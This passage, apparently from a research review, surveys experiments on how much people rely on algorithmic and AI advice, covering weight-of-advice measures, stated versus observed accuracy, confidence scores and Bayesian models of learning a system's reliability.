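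In the usual procedure, people revise each estimate before they go on to the next question. A small trial run revealed a problem with this. Workers who could see the simple two-feature formula made initial estimates that were already closer to the model's, presumably because they had learned its pricing rule from earlier apartments. The weight of advice would not have captured this influence, because it came before the initial estimate. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore collected initial estimates for all twelve apartments before anyone saw the model.

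| What workers saw | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| Two features, formula visible | 0.64 |
| Eight features, formula visible | 0.64 |
| Two features, formula hidden | 0.55 |
| Eight features, formula hidden | 0.60 |
| "Human Expert" | 0.61 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had predicted that people would give more weight to the visible two-feature model than to the hidden eight-feature one, but the difference between 0.64 and 0.60 was not statistically significant. The label "Human Expert" made no significant difference either. They suspect their result differs from that of Logg and colleagues because their workers got to know the model, or the supposed expert, over twelve apartments. All the weights may be slightly too high because they took absolute values in the formula, so a person who moved from 150 to 145 after advice of 163 would score 0.38 instead of −0.38.

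*Do People Rely on ChatGPT More than Their Peers to Detect Deepfake News?* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) reports an experiment at the University of Osaka that compared advice from ChatGPT with advice from other students. The 87 participants, all students, read thirty Japanese news articles: ten written by people, ten generated by the language model GPT-2, and ten that began with human text and continued with GPT-2's. They estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT (running GPT-4) or another student, and then answered again. Each student's bonus depended on the accuracy of one of their sixty answers, chosen at random.

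The students gave an average weight of 0.592 to advice from ChatGPT and 0.326 to advice from other students. The two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate, scoring 0.721 and 0.719 on average, where 1 is exactly right. That suggests the students responded more to the source of the advice than to its quality. However, unlike Logg's participants, they did not all see the same numbers. If ChatGPT's estimates tended to be closer to the students' own answers, or further away, that could also have affected the weights.

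Fu and Hanaki left out the 116 trials (4.4% of the total) on which the initial judgement equalled the advice, and they kept negative weights. To include the missing trials, they also ran a two-stage analysis based on *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021), which separates whether people change their answer from how far they then move. A larger gap between the first answer and the advice made students more likely to change, but those who changed moved a smaller share of the distance. This would produce the pattern that Schultze and colleagues found, with low weights for both near and distant advice. The source of the advice affected both stages, not just the first, as in the reanalysis of Logg's data.

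In 2025 Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students, who gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.505, advice from students in earlier sessions 0.322, and advice from academic linguists 0.551. The students didn't know that the linguists, with an average score of 0.692, had been less accurate than ChatGPT. In the earlier sessions, ChatGPT's weight had been higher than the linguists' 0.551, and Fu and Hanaki think beliefs about AI detectors may have changed between the two sets of sessions.

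These results make it doubtful that people have a general preference for algorithms or for humans. In the Osaka study, ChatGPT influenced people much more than fellow students did, but not more than linguists tested in the same year. In the New York apartment study, a model influenced people no more than a supposed expert did. Studies may disagree partly because researchers chose different humans for the comparison.

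### Changes in confidence

Advice can affect people even when they give it a weight of 0. Schultze and colleagues found that such advice could make people more confident in their final answer, and that the closer it was to their first answer, the more it raised their confidence. Someone who estimates 150, sees that an advisor said 151 and stays at 150 may well feel reassured. To detect this, researchers have to ask people how sure they are before and after the advice.

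Measuring confidence can also reveal changes that yes-or-no answers miss, since a worker in a speed-dating task may still answer no but be less sure of it. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) used the confidence people reported on each trial, among other information, to predict how much trust and influence different advisors would gain.

The simplest way to measure the change is to subtract the first percentage from the second, but equal differences can represent very unequal amounts of evidence. A person who goes from 50% to 60% has become slightly less unsure, while one who goes from 89% to 99% has cut the chance of being wrong from 11 in 100 to 1 in 100. The difference is visible in the odds, which are p/(1 − p) for an answer with probability p. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

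| Change in confidence | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 89% to 99% | 8.1 | 99 | 12.2 | 2.50 |

Both people moved ten points, but the second needed about six times as much evidence on the log-odds scale. This scale connects directly with the accuracy belief. On the same assumptions as in the earlier formula for switching, if a person thinks a model is right with probability a, its recommendation should multiply their odds for the recommended answer by a/(1 − a). If the recommendation produced the first change in the table, the person must think the model is right 60% of the time, compared with 92% for the second change.

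The speed-dating worker from earlier, who thinks the model is 80% accurate, should switch to yes if she was 70% sure of no, but not if she was 90% sure. Her confidence in yes should rise by 33 points in the first case and 21 in the second. In both cases, though, the odds of yes should grow fourfold, a change of 1.39 in log-odds. Of these measures, only the change in log-odds stays the same when her belief about the model's accuracy does.

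That advantage depends on people updating as the formula assumes and reporting their confidence accurately. Small errors matter much more near the ends of the scale. If people round to the nearest whole number, a report of 99% could mean anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, a range of 1.1 in log-odds, whereas the same rounding at 50% covers a range of 0.04. An answer of 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to replace it with something lower. If they choose 99.5%, a change from 99% to 100% counts as 0.70. If they choose 99.9%, it counts as 2.31, and a few very confident participants could then dominate an average.

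Weight of advice can be misleading when a model recommends a probability rather than a plain yes or no, because two independent pieces of evidence for yes are stronger together than either is alone. Suppose that yes and no were equally likely to begin with, that a person's own information makes yes 60% likely, and that separate information leads the model to put it at 70%. The combined probability is 78%, so the person should go past the model's figure, and the weight of advice would be 1.78. A researcher who truncated it to 1 would be treating a reasonable response as an error.

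### Comparing whole distributions of belief

A person's belief about a quantity usually includes more than a single best guess. Someone who answers 150 might think 140 and 160 quite possible too, and advice can change how likely those values seem without changing the answer. Elhamdadi and colleagues, who study trust in charts and other displays of data, propose measuring the change in the whole belief. They took the idea from how Yin and colleagues counted revised predictions, and they suggest two standard measures of the difference between probability distributions.

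The Kullback–Leibler divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old for each possible answer, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. The Earth Mover's Distance treats probability as a pile of earth and finds the least work needed to turn the old pile into the new one, where work is the amount moved times the distance.

Suppose a person first gives 150 a probability of 50%, and 140 and 160 a probability of 25% each. After hearing advice of 151, the person gives 150 a probability of 80% and the others 10% each. The best guess hasn't moved, so the weight of advice is 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.19, and the Earth Mover's Distance is 3, because 15% of the probability has moved ten units inwards from each side. If the outer possibilities had been 50 and 250, the divergence would still be 0.19 but the distance would be 30.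 The Earth Mover's Distance takes account of how far apart the answers are, which makes sense for prices or dates, while the divergence depends only on the probabilities.

For a yes-or-no question, the Earth Mover's Distance is the change in confidence, if we count yes and no as one unit apart. It therefore treats a move from 50% to 60% as equal to a move from 89% to 99%. The divergence is 0.02 for the first move and 0.08 for the second, a less sharp separation than log-odds give.

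Neither measure gives the direction of the change. Direction matters to Elhamdadi and colleagues because they interpret movement towards the information as trust and movement away from it as distrust. In their example, a reader sees a chart of rising vaccination and falling infection and becomes more sceptical of the vaccine. A researcher who used only the size of the change might rate that reader as highly trusting.

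A large change may also mean only that the information was surprising. Weight of advice accounts for this by dividing the change by the distance to the advice, but the two distribution measures do not. Elhamdadi and colleagues suggest splitting the change into the message a person takes from the chart and the weight they give it, with the weight representing trust. They have not tested this, and they say that modelling the two parts would take many controlled experiments. Researchers would also have to get people to express a whole distribution of belief before and after seeing the information, for example by marking a range on a scale or adjusting the slope of a line.

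## The effect of telling people how accurate the model is

Often the only thing people know about a model's quality is an accuracy figure from its developer, such as "90% accurate". Developers usually measure this on held-out data, which are past cases they did not use to train the model. The figure may not apply to a user's own cases, which can differ from the test cases. Yin and colleagues therefore ran three speed-dating experiments, with 3,793 workers in all, to test whether a stated accuracy makes people follow a model more, and whether it still does so once they have seen the model's accuracy in practice.

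### Stated accuracy before any feedback

In the first experiment, 1,994 workers judged the same forty pairs of daters in two blocks of twenty. One group read nothing about the model's accuracy. Four other groups each read that researchers had tested the model on a large data set of speed daters and found it to be 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate. These groups saw a reminder of their figure with every recommendation. Every worker received $1.50, and some could also earn a bonus of up to $4.

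All four stated accuracies were true. Yin and colleagues built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 held-out daters but gave identical answers for the forty pairs in the experiment. Workers were randomly assigned to the groups, so if the 90% group switched more often than the 60% group, the stated accuracy was almost certainly the reason.

Workers followed the model more when its stated accuracy was high, a pattern summarised in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023). Workers who saw no figure agreed with the model in about 75% of their final judgements, and switched to its answer in about 30% of the cases where they had first disagreed. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made little difference, while 90% or 95% raised agreement to about 80%. Yin and colleagues compared every pair of groups and found 39 significant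 differences, all but two of them between a group that had seen 90% or 95% and a group that had seen 60%, 70% or nothing. Nobody asked the workers who saw no figure how accurate they thought the model was, but they may have assumed it was moderately good.

Even the 90% and 95% groups followed the model less than those figures would justify. By the earlier formula, someone who believes a model is 95% accurate should reject its recommendation only when more than 95% sure of the opposite answer. Few workers had grounds for such confidence, because the model was right about 80% of the pairs in the first block and only 68 of the 1,994 workers did as well on their own.

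To measure the size of the effect, Yin and colleagues used eta squared (η²), the share of the variation in people's scores that lies between the groups:

η² = (sum of squares between groups) / (total sum of squares)

The numerator of η² is the sum of the squared distances between each worker's group average and the overall average, with one term per worker. The denominator is the same sum with each worker's own score in place of the group average. η² is 0 if every group has the same average, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group has the same score.

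| Measure | η² of stated accuracy, first block | η² of stated accuracy, second block |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

In the first block, stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in the switch fraction (η² = 0.061). Switch fractions vary a great deal by chance, which lowers this percentage. If we treat the five groups as two levels, with 90% and 95% as high and the rest as low, the effect corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation between the levels. The effect on the agreement fraction was smaller, as we would expect, because initial agreement makes up most of that score.

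The bonus had no significant effect on switching, agreement or self-reported trust. Workers with money at stake responded to the stated accuracy much as the others did, although ten cents an answer is a weak test of whether stakes matter.

### After workers saw the model's score

Between the two blocks, a screen showed workers how many of the first twenty pairs they and the model had got right. The model's score was always 80%. Stated accuracy still had a significant effect in the second block, but η² for the switch fraction fell from 0.061 to 0.014. Because η² is a ratio of squares, the gap between the groups shrank proportionally less than η² did. On the same two-level assumption, it roughly halved, from half a standard deviation to a quarter. Only five pairs of groups now differed significantly in switching, and four of these compared a 60% group with a 90% or 95% group.

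The feedback may have mattered more than it should have. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get sixteen or fewer of twenty cases right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is only weak evidence against the stated 90%. Someone who knew that the developer had tested the model on 500 cases, and thought that the new cases were of the same kind, could pool the results to get 466 correct out of 520, or 89.6%. For a model with a stated accuracy of 60%, the pooled figure is 60.8%. The two groups should then have remained almost as far apart as before.

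But workers knew only that the data set was "large", and they may have doubted that it resembled the pairs they were judging. Yin and colleagues think it is probably good for people to rely on their own observations when the test data differ a lot from the real cases. They also warn that people may reject an accurate model because it happened to do badly on the first few cases they saw.

### When the observed accuracy is very low or very high

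The second experiment repeated the first with scores other than 80%. The 757 new workers saw a stated accuracy of either 60% or 90%, and the model was then right about either 55% or 100% of the pairs. Yin and colleagues had to use different pairs of daters for the two levels of observed accuracy, so they could compare stated accuracies only within each level.

Before the feedback, workers at both levels followed the model more if its stated accuracy was 90%. After the feedback, this difference remained among workers who had seen a perfect score but was no longer significant among those who had seen 55%.

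Workers had good reason to disregard a stated accuracy of 90% after the model scored 55%, because a model that is 90% accurate would get eleven or fewer of twenty cases right only about once in 17,000 attempts. They had at least as much reason to disregard a stated 60% after a perfect score, which a 60% accurate model would achieve about once in 27,000 attempts. On this reasoning, the stated accuracy should have lost most of its influence in both cases, but it did so only after the poor score. This may be partly because the stated accuracy already had a stronger effect in the 100% version before the feedback.

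The third experiment tested the effect of observed accuracy itself. Yin and colleagues told 1,042 workers that the model's accuracy was 50% or 90%, and varied its answers in the first block so that it scored 55%, 80% or 100%. To isolate the effect of that score, they showed all workers the same answers in the second block, after the feedback, and 80% of these were right. The first-block score significantly affected how often workers followed the model in the second block, whichever stated accuracy they had seen.

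In the third experiment, stated accuracy also had an effect in the second block, even among workers who had seen a score of only 55%. In the second experiment, it had no significant effect on workers who had seen that score. Yin and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the third experiment compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, while the second compared 60% and 90%. A sample large enough to detect the effect of a 40-point gap might be too small to detect the effect of a 30-point gap.

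This is plausible, because the second experiment had about 190 workers in each group and could easily have missed a modest effect. If the true difference had been a quarter of a standard deviation, as in the first experiment after feedback, a test with groups that size would have missed it about a third of the time. The third experiment had slightly smaller groups, so a larger sample doesn't explain its significant result.

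The experiments differ in two other ways. On a yes-or-no question, a model with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so a worker who believes that figure has no reason to follow the model. Lowering the stated accuracy from 60% to 50% may therefore matter more than other ten-point steps. Also, only 55% of the recommendations in the second block were right in the second experiment, compared with 80% in the third. Some of the second experiment's recommendations may have looked so implausible that workers rejected them whatever the stated accuracy.

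A later experiment makes the quality of the recommendations a less likely explanation. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) again compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%, but after people had seen a score of 55% or 95%. In the second block, 80% of the recommendations were right for everyone. A higher stated accuracy made people switch more only if they had seen the high score. The averages imply a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations after a score of 95%, and practically none after 55%. About 600 people had seen the low score, so this is better evidence than the second experiment. It suggests that a low score largely cancels the difference between a stated 60% and a stated 90%, and that the third experiment differed because of the 50% figure.

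### Why people followed the model more after feedback

In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose significantly from the first block to the second in every group, including the groups that were told the model was 95% accurate and then saw it achieve 80%. Yin and colleagues considered three comparisons that workers might make when they see the feedback screen.

| What workers compare | When they should follow the model more | What happened |
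|---|---|---|
| The model's observed accuracy with its stated accuracy | The model did better than stated | The 90% and 95% groups followed it more, although it did worse than stated |
| Their own accuracy with the model's stated accuracy | The stated figure is higher than their own score | Workers who had beaten the stated figure still followed it more |
| Their own accuracy with the model's observed accuracy | The model did better than they did | Mostly as predicted, with one exception |

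To distinguish between the last two accounts, they looked at the 176 workers in the 60% and 70% groups whose own score was higher than the stated accuracy but lower than 80%. If these workers compared their own score with the stated accuracy, they should have followed the model less after the feedback. Instead, their switch fractions rose by 0.11 to 0.23, depending on the group. The rise was significant for the 146 workers in the 60% groups, but not for the 30 in the 70% groups.

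The exception was a group of workers in the second experiment who had read that the model was 90% accurate, seen it score 55%, and done even worse themselves. They should have followed it more, since it had still outscored them. But their agreement fraction barely rose, their switch fraction and self-reported trust fell slightly, and none of these changes was significant. Yin and colleagues think the large gap between the stated and observed accuracy offset the comparison with the workers' own scores. Such a gap may reasonably make people suspect that the model has other faults.

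The best of the three accounts is that people compare their own scores with the model's, but the first experiment was an easy test of it. Nearly everyone had done worse than the model, so the account predicts that nearly everyone should follow it more. We would see the same result if people grew used to the model or became too tired to question its recommendations. Every worker saw the feedback screen, so there was no comparison group. The few workers who hadn't done worse than the model are some evidence against these alternatives, because they also went through a second block and didn't follow the model more.

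The feedback screen also showed workers both the model's score, which should change their accuracy belief, and their own score, which should change their confidence in their initial judgements. Suppose a worker reads "95%" but privately assumes that the model is right 75% of the time, and is typically 80% sure of her own answers, so she sees no reason to switch. The screen then shows that the model got 80% right and she got 60%. Her accuracy belief rises by only five points, but if her confidence falls by twenty, she should now switch on most disagreements. A researcher who looked only at the switch fraction might conclude that her opinion of the model had improved a lot, when the change was mainly in her confidence in her own answers.

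Based on this, Yin and colleagues suggest that people could make some predictions on their own before using a model, so that they learn how good they are at the task.

### Explaining what a percentage means

People may also fail to act on a stated accuracy because they don't understand it. He and colleagues tested this with 281 people from Prolific, another online recruitment platform. Each person decided whether to grant ten loans, using details such as the applicant's income and credit history, and then decided again after seeing a system's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also read that the system was 75% accurate. The rest read the same figure and a statement that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, or the punctuality of French trains.

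Neither the figure nor the comparisons significantly affected the agreement or switch fraction. The comparisons may even have made decisions worse. People who saw them made the right final decision 48% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the figure and 54% for those who saw neither. Following every recommendation would have given 70%, since the system was right about seven of the ten loans.

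There is limited evidence that the comparisons improved understanding. People who knew the subject of their comparison well rated their understanding of the system at about 3.4 out of 5, while those who knew it least rated theirs at 2.9. But the group shown comparisons didn't give significantly higher ratings than the other groups, and He and colleagues didn't test what people actually understood. In a follow-up, 248 people each saw all three comparisons. They knew far more about weather forecasts than about French trains, but they relied on the system equally in both cases.

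The lack of any effect from the 75% figure fits the speed-dating results, in which stated accuracies of 60% and 70% also made little difference and people responded only to 90% and above. He and colleagues chose 75% so that following the system would carry some risk. They planned their sample to detect an effect about as large as the one Yin and colleagues found across the whole range from no figure to 95%. A single moderate figure would probably have a smaller effect, which they could easily have missed.

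He and colleagues suggest that people followed the system too little because they overestimated their own skill. In a pilot, twenty people without advice got only 43% of the loans right, although the loans were deliberately chosen to include hard cases. Overconfidence would also explain why the speed-dating workers followed the model more once they had seen their own scores. However, the researchers never asked people how well they thought they were doing, so this explanation remains a guess. They also suspect that the comparisons made people more aware of the risk of following the system. This second explanation is harder to accept, because agreement and switching did not fall significantly.

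### Confidence in single predictions

People can't tell from a model's overall accuracy which of its recommendations are likely to be wrong. Many models can also give a confidence score for each prediction, which is the model's estimate of the probability that the prediction is right. Rechkemmer and Yin showed 1,224 Mechanical Turk workers both kinds of information. The confidence scores were between 0.5 and 0.8 for half of the groups and between 0.8 and 1 for the others. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the observed accuracy in the first block was 55% or 95%. After each final judgement, workers also estimated how likely the recommendation was to be correct.

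The table gives the effects in the second block as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Measure | High rather than low confidence scores | Stated 90% rather than 60% | Observed 95% rather than 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the recommendations are correct | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch fraction | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
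| Self-reported trust | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

High confidence scores made workers think the recommendations were more likely to be correct, but didn't make them follow the recommendations more often. Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on behaviour. In the supplementary tables, Rechkemmer and Yin report its η² for the switch fraction as 0.126, compared with 0.009 for stated accuracy and 0.001 for confidence. The comparison somewhat favours observed accuracy because it differed by forty points between the groups, while stated accuracy differed by thirty.

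One of Rechkemmer and Yin's two explanations for the gap between belief and behaviour is that people may switch only if their belief in a recommendation passes some threshold, so a moderate rise in belief often changes nothing. The earlier formula has such a threshold, but it can't fully explain the gap. In the first block, among workers who saw the less accurate models, high confidence scores raised belief by about seven percentage points and a high stated accuracy raised it by less than three, but their effects on switching were almost the same (0.15 and 0.17). If belief determined switching, the confidence scores should have had the larger effect.

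Their other explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Workers saw a score between 0 and 1 and then gave their own estimate on the same scale, so they may have stayed near the model's number without believing it. This explanation fits the results better, and it means that a direct question about accuracy isn't always a reliable measure of what a person believes.

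Zhang and colleagues found that people switched more often when a prediction came with a high confidence score. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that confidence matters more when people have no other information about the model's performance. The design of their experiment may also have weakened the effect. Each worker saw either only low scores or only high ones, which makes it hard to tell what counts as a high score. In half of the groups, the feedback also contradicted the scores. A worker who has seen a model get 55% right with scores above 0.8 has good reason to ignore later scores.

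### Different advisors and different purposes

A stated accuracy may also affect people differently depending on who gives the advice and what the advice is for. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 Mechanical Turk workers to imagine they owned a house and estimate its value. Some had to decide whether to sell it, while others had to report its value on an application for a business loan. The advice came from either an algorithm called eValEstate or an estate agent called Val Jones. Half of the workers read that 90% of the advisor's assessments came within $5,000 of the sale price.

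The advice was always 6% below the worker's first estimate, so differences in the distance between the two couldn't affect the weight of advice. When workers were deciding whether to sell, the accuracy figure raised the average weight on the algorithm's advice from 0.53 to 0.65. When they were filling in a loan application, the figure made no difference to that weight (0.72 without it and 0.70 with it), but the weight on the estate agent's advice rose from 0.58 to 0.79.

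Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted this. They expected someone who may have to justify a number to a lender to examine the advisor more critically, and thought that person might then notice that "90% accurate" also means wrong one time in ten. Earlier research suggests that people forgive such errors less readily in an algorithm than in a person. But workers may also have had less room to increase the weight they gave the algorithm, since it was already high on the loan application. In a supplementary experiment, workers who wanted to appear objective had a stronger preference for the algorithm, which supports part of this explanation.

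The evidence is fairly weak. Among workers with the algorithm, the difference between the two purposes was only marginally significant, even on a one-sided test. The workers earned a flat dollar, and no lender saw their numbers. Workers with the loan application rated their concern about justifying the advice at 3.8 out of 7, only slightly higher than the 3.4 among workers deciding whether to sell. In a pilot, people gave about the same weight to advisors with stated accuracies of 90% and 99%. Stated accuracies of 90% and 95% also had similar effects in the speed-dating experiment.

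Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, found a more uniform effect when they compared advice from algorithms, human experts, and systems that combine an algorithm with human oversight. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but didn't use their advice more than advice from the other sources. When participants were told explicitly how accurate the sources were, they used advice from all three more, and they used the more accurate sources most, whatever their type.

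People who thought a given source was more accurate also tended to use its advice more. This is only a correlation, and people might use advice for some other reason and then rate its source more highly. Still, an explicit figure seems to affect people more than a general impression that one kind of advisor is better than another. When Kennedy and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of models for predicting reoffending, stated accuracy was also among the features that most affected their choices, along with the size of the training data and who had made the algorithm.

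### From simple classifiers to AI assistants

Most of these experiments used online workers, small payments and tasks that need no special knowledge. Yin and colleagues found no general differences by age, gender or education, but they warn that doctors making life-or-death decisions may respond differently. The effect also depends on the task. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, people's initial judgements about the daters were right only 54% of the time in the first block and 63% in the second. Experts who are better than the model would learn from a feedback screen to follow it less. The workers who judged speed daters used the model for only one session, so the results don't show how long people take to notice that a stated accuracy is wrong.

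The models were also simple. The developer of a classifier that answers yes or no to one kind of question can measure and state its overall accuracy. A conversational assistant answers questions on almost any subject and may be much better at some than at others, so one overall figure would be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, researchers who study persuasion by large language models, the systems behind such assistants, had not systematically varied either the stated or the observed accuracy. The paper's own experiments varied only the observed accuracy. Yuan, Allott and Kissine, in *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, plan to show 180 people conflicting answers from a generative AI and a human, and to describe one or the other as more accurate, but they have no results yet.

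Warnings that don't give the model's accuracy are much more common. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants read a warning that the advisor might not always be correct and a request to think critically. In the first conversation, before participants had any feedback, the advisor (GPT-4.5) persuaded 81% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the right answer and 61% when it argued for the wrong one. Participants had been very sure of their original answers to these questions. Everyone read the warning, so we can't tell whether it had any effect, but most people were still open to persuasion after reading it.

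*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images with advice from a language model. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on words the model was unsure of, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. The review treats the results as evidence that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. Similarly, the confidence scores in the speed-dating task changed what workers said about the recommendations but not how often the workers followed them.

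Information about individual answers may suit assistants better than an overall accuracy figure. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, but judge it better when the answers include phrases that express uncertainty (reported by UC Irvine, 2025). *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested several ways to show a chatbot's confidence, such as percentages and verbal labels, on questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Once participants learned whether an answer was right, its correctness accounted for 59% of the variation in their impressions of the chatbot, after allowing for the other factors. Observed accuracy also had a large effect on the speed-dating workers. But it is much easier to think badly of an answer known to be wrong than to decide whether to follow the next one.

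## Learning a model's accuracy when outcomes are shown

In the speed-dating experiments, workers saw the model's score only once, after twenty pairs. Other researchers show people the outcome after every recommendation. This lets the researchers track how people's opinions of a model form from case to case and compare those opinions with what the outcomes justify.

### Ratings and reliance in the glass factory

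Yu and colleagues did this in the glass-factory experiment, where a monitor's warning light was the only clue to whether a glass was faulty. Twenty-two students and IT professionals each used four simulated monitors, which correctly classified 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the glasses. Participants used each monitor for a block of thirty trials and knew that every block had a new monitor. The perfect monitor always came first, and the others followed in random order. After each outcome, participants won or lost a fictional $100 and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. Yu and colleagues excluded one person who had used only the ends of the scale, which left 21.

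Yu and colleagues rescaled the ratings so that each person's lowest was 0 and highest was 1. Average ratings of the three imperfect monitors began at around 0.6 and then diverged. The average for the perfect monitor settled at 1 after 13 trials. The averages for the 90% and 80% monitors settled after 20 to 25 trials, and the average for the 70% monitor settled after about 26, having fallen as low as 0.33. These points are approximate because Yu and colleagues read them off smoothed curves. By the end, the average ratings were in the same order as the accuracies, even though neighbouring monitors differed by only about three errors in thirty trials.

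Yu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9996 between accuracy and the average ratings over the last five trials. This is less impressive than it looks, because it is calculated from only four averages, one for each monitor, and almost any four averages in the right order would give a high correlation. Averages of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, for example, are far from evenly spaced but would still give 0.98. The correlation also doesn't mean that people knew how accurate the monitors were. A rescaled rating of 0.33 is low for that person, but it isn't an estimate that the monitor is right 33% of the time.

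Averages also hide differences between people. In *Do I Trust a Machine?*, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2018) divided the same 21 participants into two groups by their final ratings. In the larger group, of 13 people, the average final ratings of the imperfect monitors ranged from 0.08 to 0.73. The other eight people rated all three between 0.70 and 0.94, and not in order of accuracy. The groups were bound to differ because they were defined by the final ratings, and eight people are too few to show that they represent a distinct type of user. Still, the near-perfect correlation clearly doesn't hold for everyone.

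Seeing outcomes changed people's behaviour much less than it changed their ratings. People followed even the weakest monitor about nine times in ten, and by the end it was the only one they relied on significantly less than the perfect monitor. Yu and colleagues conclude that people's threshold for acceptable accuracy is between 70% and 80%. With 21 participants, however, the study could easily have missed a smaller drop for the 80% monitor.

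A threshold of 70% or more would make little sense in this task, because people do best by always following any monitor that is right more than half the time. Someone who follows a 70% monitor on nine trials in ten, and picks the exceptions at random, will be right 66% of the time instead of 70%. Yu and colleagues suggest that people in the larger group may have thought the 70% monitor was worse than chance. They may also have been trying to guess which of its recommendations were wrong.

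Nobody gave an initial judgement, so the reliance scores measure whether people followed the recommendations but can't show whether they changed their judgements. Another weakness is that the perfect monitor always appeared at the same point in the order. People who had just seen thirty correct recommendations may have judged the later monitors more harshly.

Everyone in the glass factory saw the outcomes, so some of the changes might have come from practice or boredom. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) compares a group that received outcome feedback after each task with a group that did not. With feedback, people followed the AI's predictions more over time on average, but less after a bad experience with it. Neither pattern appeared in the group without feedback. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that seeing the outcomes caused the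 changes, since both groups had the same amount of practice.

### How much people should learn from each outcome

Ratings of trust have no correct value, so they can't show whether people learn too quickly or too slowly. An accuracy belief is different, because probability theory gives a benchmark for it. Researchers commonly use the Beta-Bernoulli rule, which assumes that each recommendation has the same unknown chance of being right:

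accuracy belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

- p is the person's accuracy belief before seeing any outcomes, from 0 to 1.
- S is the strength of that starting belief, measured as a number of imaginary earlier cases.
- c is the number of correct recommendations the person has seen.
- f is the number of wrong recommendations the person has seen.

A Bernoulli event has two possible results, here right or wrong, and the beta distribution describes how uncertain the person is about the model's accuracy. Someone with p = 0.7 and S = 10 should reason as if they had already seen ten recommendations, seven of them right. Someone with p = 0.7 and S = 2 starts from the same estimate but is much less certain of it. Suppose both see two correct recommendations, then a wrong one, then two more correct ones.

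| Latest outcome | Accuracy belief if S = 10 | Accuracy belief if S = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 7/10 = 0.70 | 1.4/2 = 0.70 |
| Right | 8/11 = 0.73 | 2.4/3 = 0.80 |
| Right | 9/12 = 0.75 | 3.4/4 = 0.85 |
| Wrong | 9/13 = 0.69 | 3.4/5 = 0.68 |
| Right | 10/14 = 0.71 | 4.4/6 = 0.73 |
| Right | 11/15 = 0.73 | 5.4/7 = 0.77 |

The observed accuracy is now 80%, but neither person should believe that the model is 80% accurate, because five cases aren't enough to outweigh what they thought before. The person who was less certain beforehand should end up closer to 80%.

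The same rule can be written as a step from one belief to the next. If we count a correct recommendation as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (S + n)

where n is the number of outcomes so far, including the new one. For the person with S = 10, the wrong recommendation gives (0 − 0.75)/13, a fall of about six points. As n grows, the steps shrink. With S = 10, the first outcome can shift the belief by at most 9 points, and the thirtieth by at most 2.5. Ratings that settle after twenty or so trials, as in the glass factory, are therefore roughly what we would expect from people who learn well. They needn't mean that people have stopped paying attention.

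### When the accuracy may change

Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, only the total numbers of correct and wrong recommendations matter. If the wrong recommendation in the example had come first or last, each person's final belief should have been the same. Ignoring order is right for a model whose accuracy never changes, but real systems can get worse when conditions change or better after an update.

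*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which the automation's accuracy usually changed without warning. Students classified ships on a map, rated their confidence, and saw an automated recommendation, which they could accept or reject. They then learned the correct answer and estimated the chance that the next recommendation would be right. In one condition, the automation was right 90% of the time for 40 decisions, 30% of the time for the next 40, and 90% of the time for the last 80. Someone who gave every outcome equal weight and had no strong starting belief would put its accuracy at 60% after the first 80 decisions, when it was actually 30%.

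On average, the students' estimates moved towards the automation's true accuracy, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The most recent outcomes had a particularly large effect. The Beta-Bernoulli rule can't produce this, because it gives an outcome from an hour ago as much weight as the latest one. One of the alternatives that Strickland and colleagues consider is the delta rule:

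new belief = old belief + α × (outcome − old belief)

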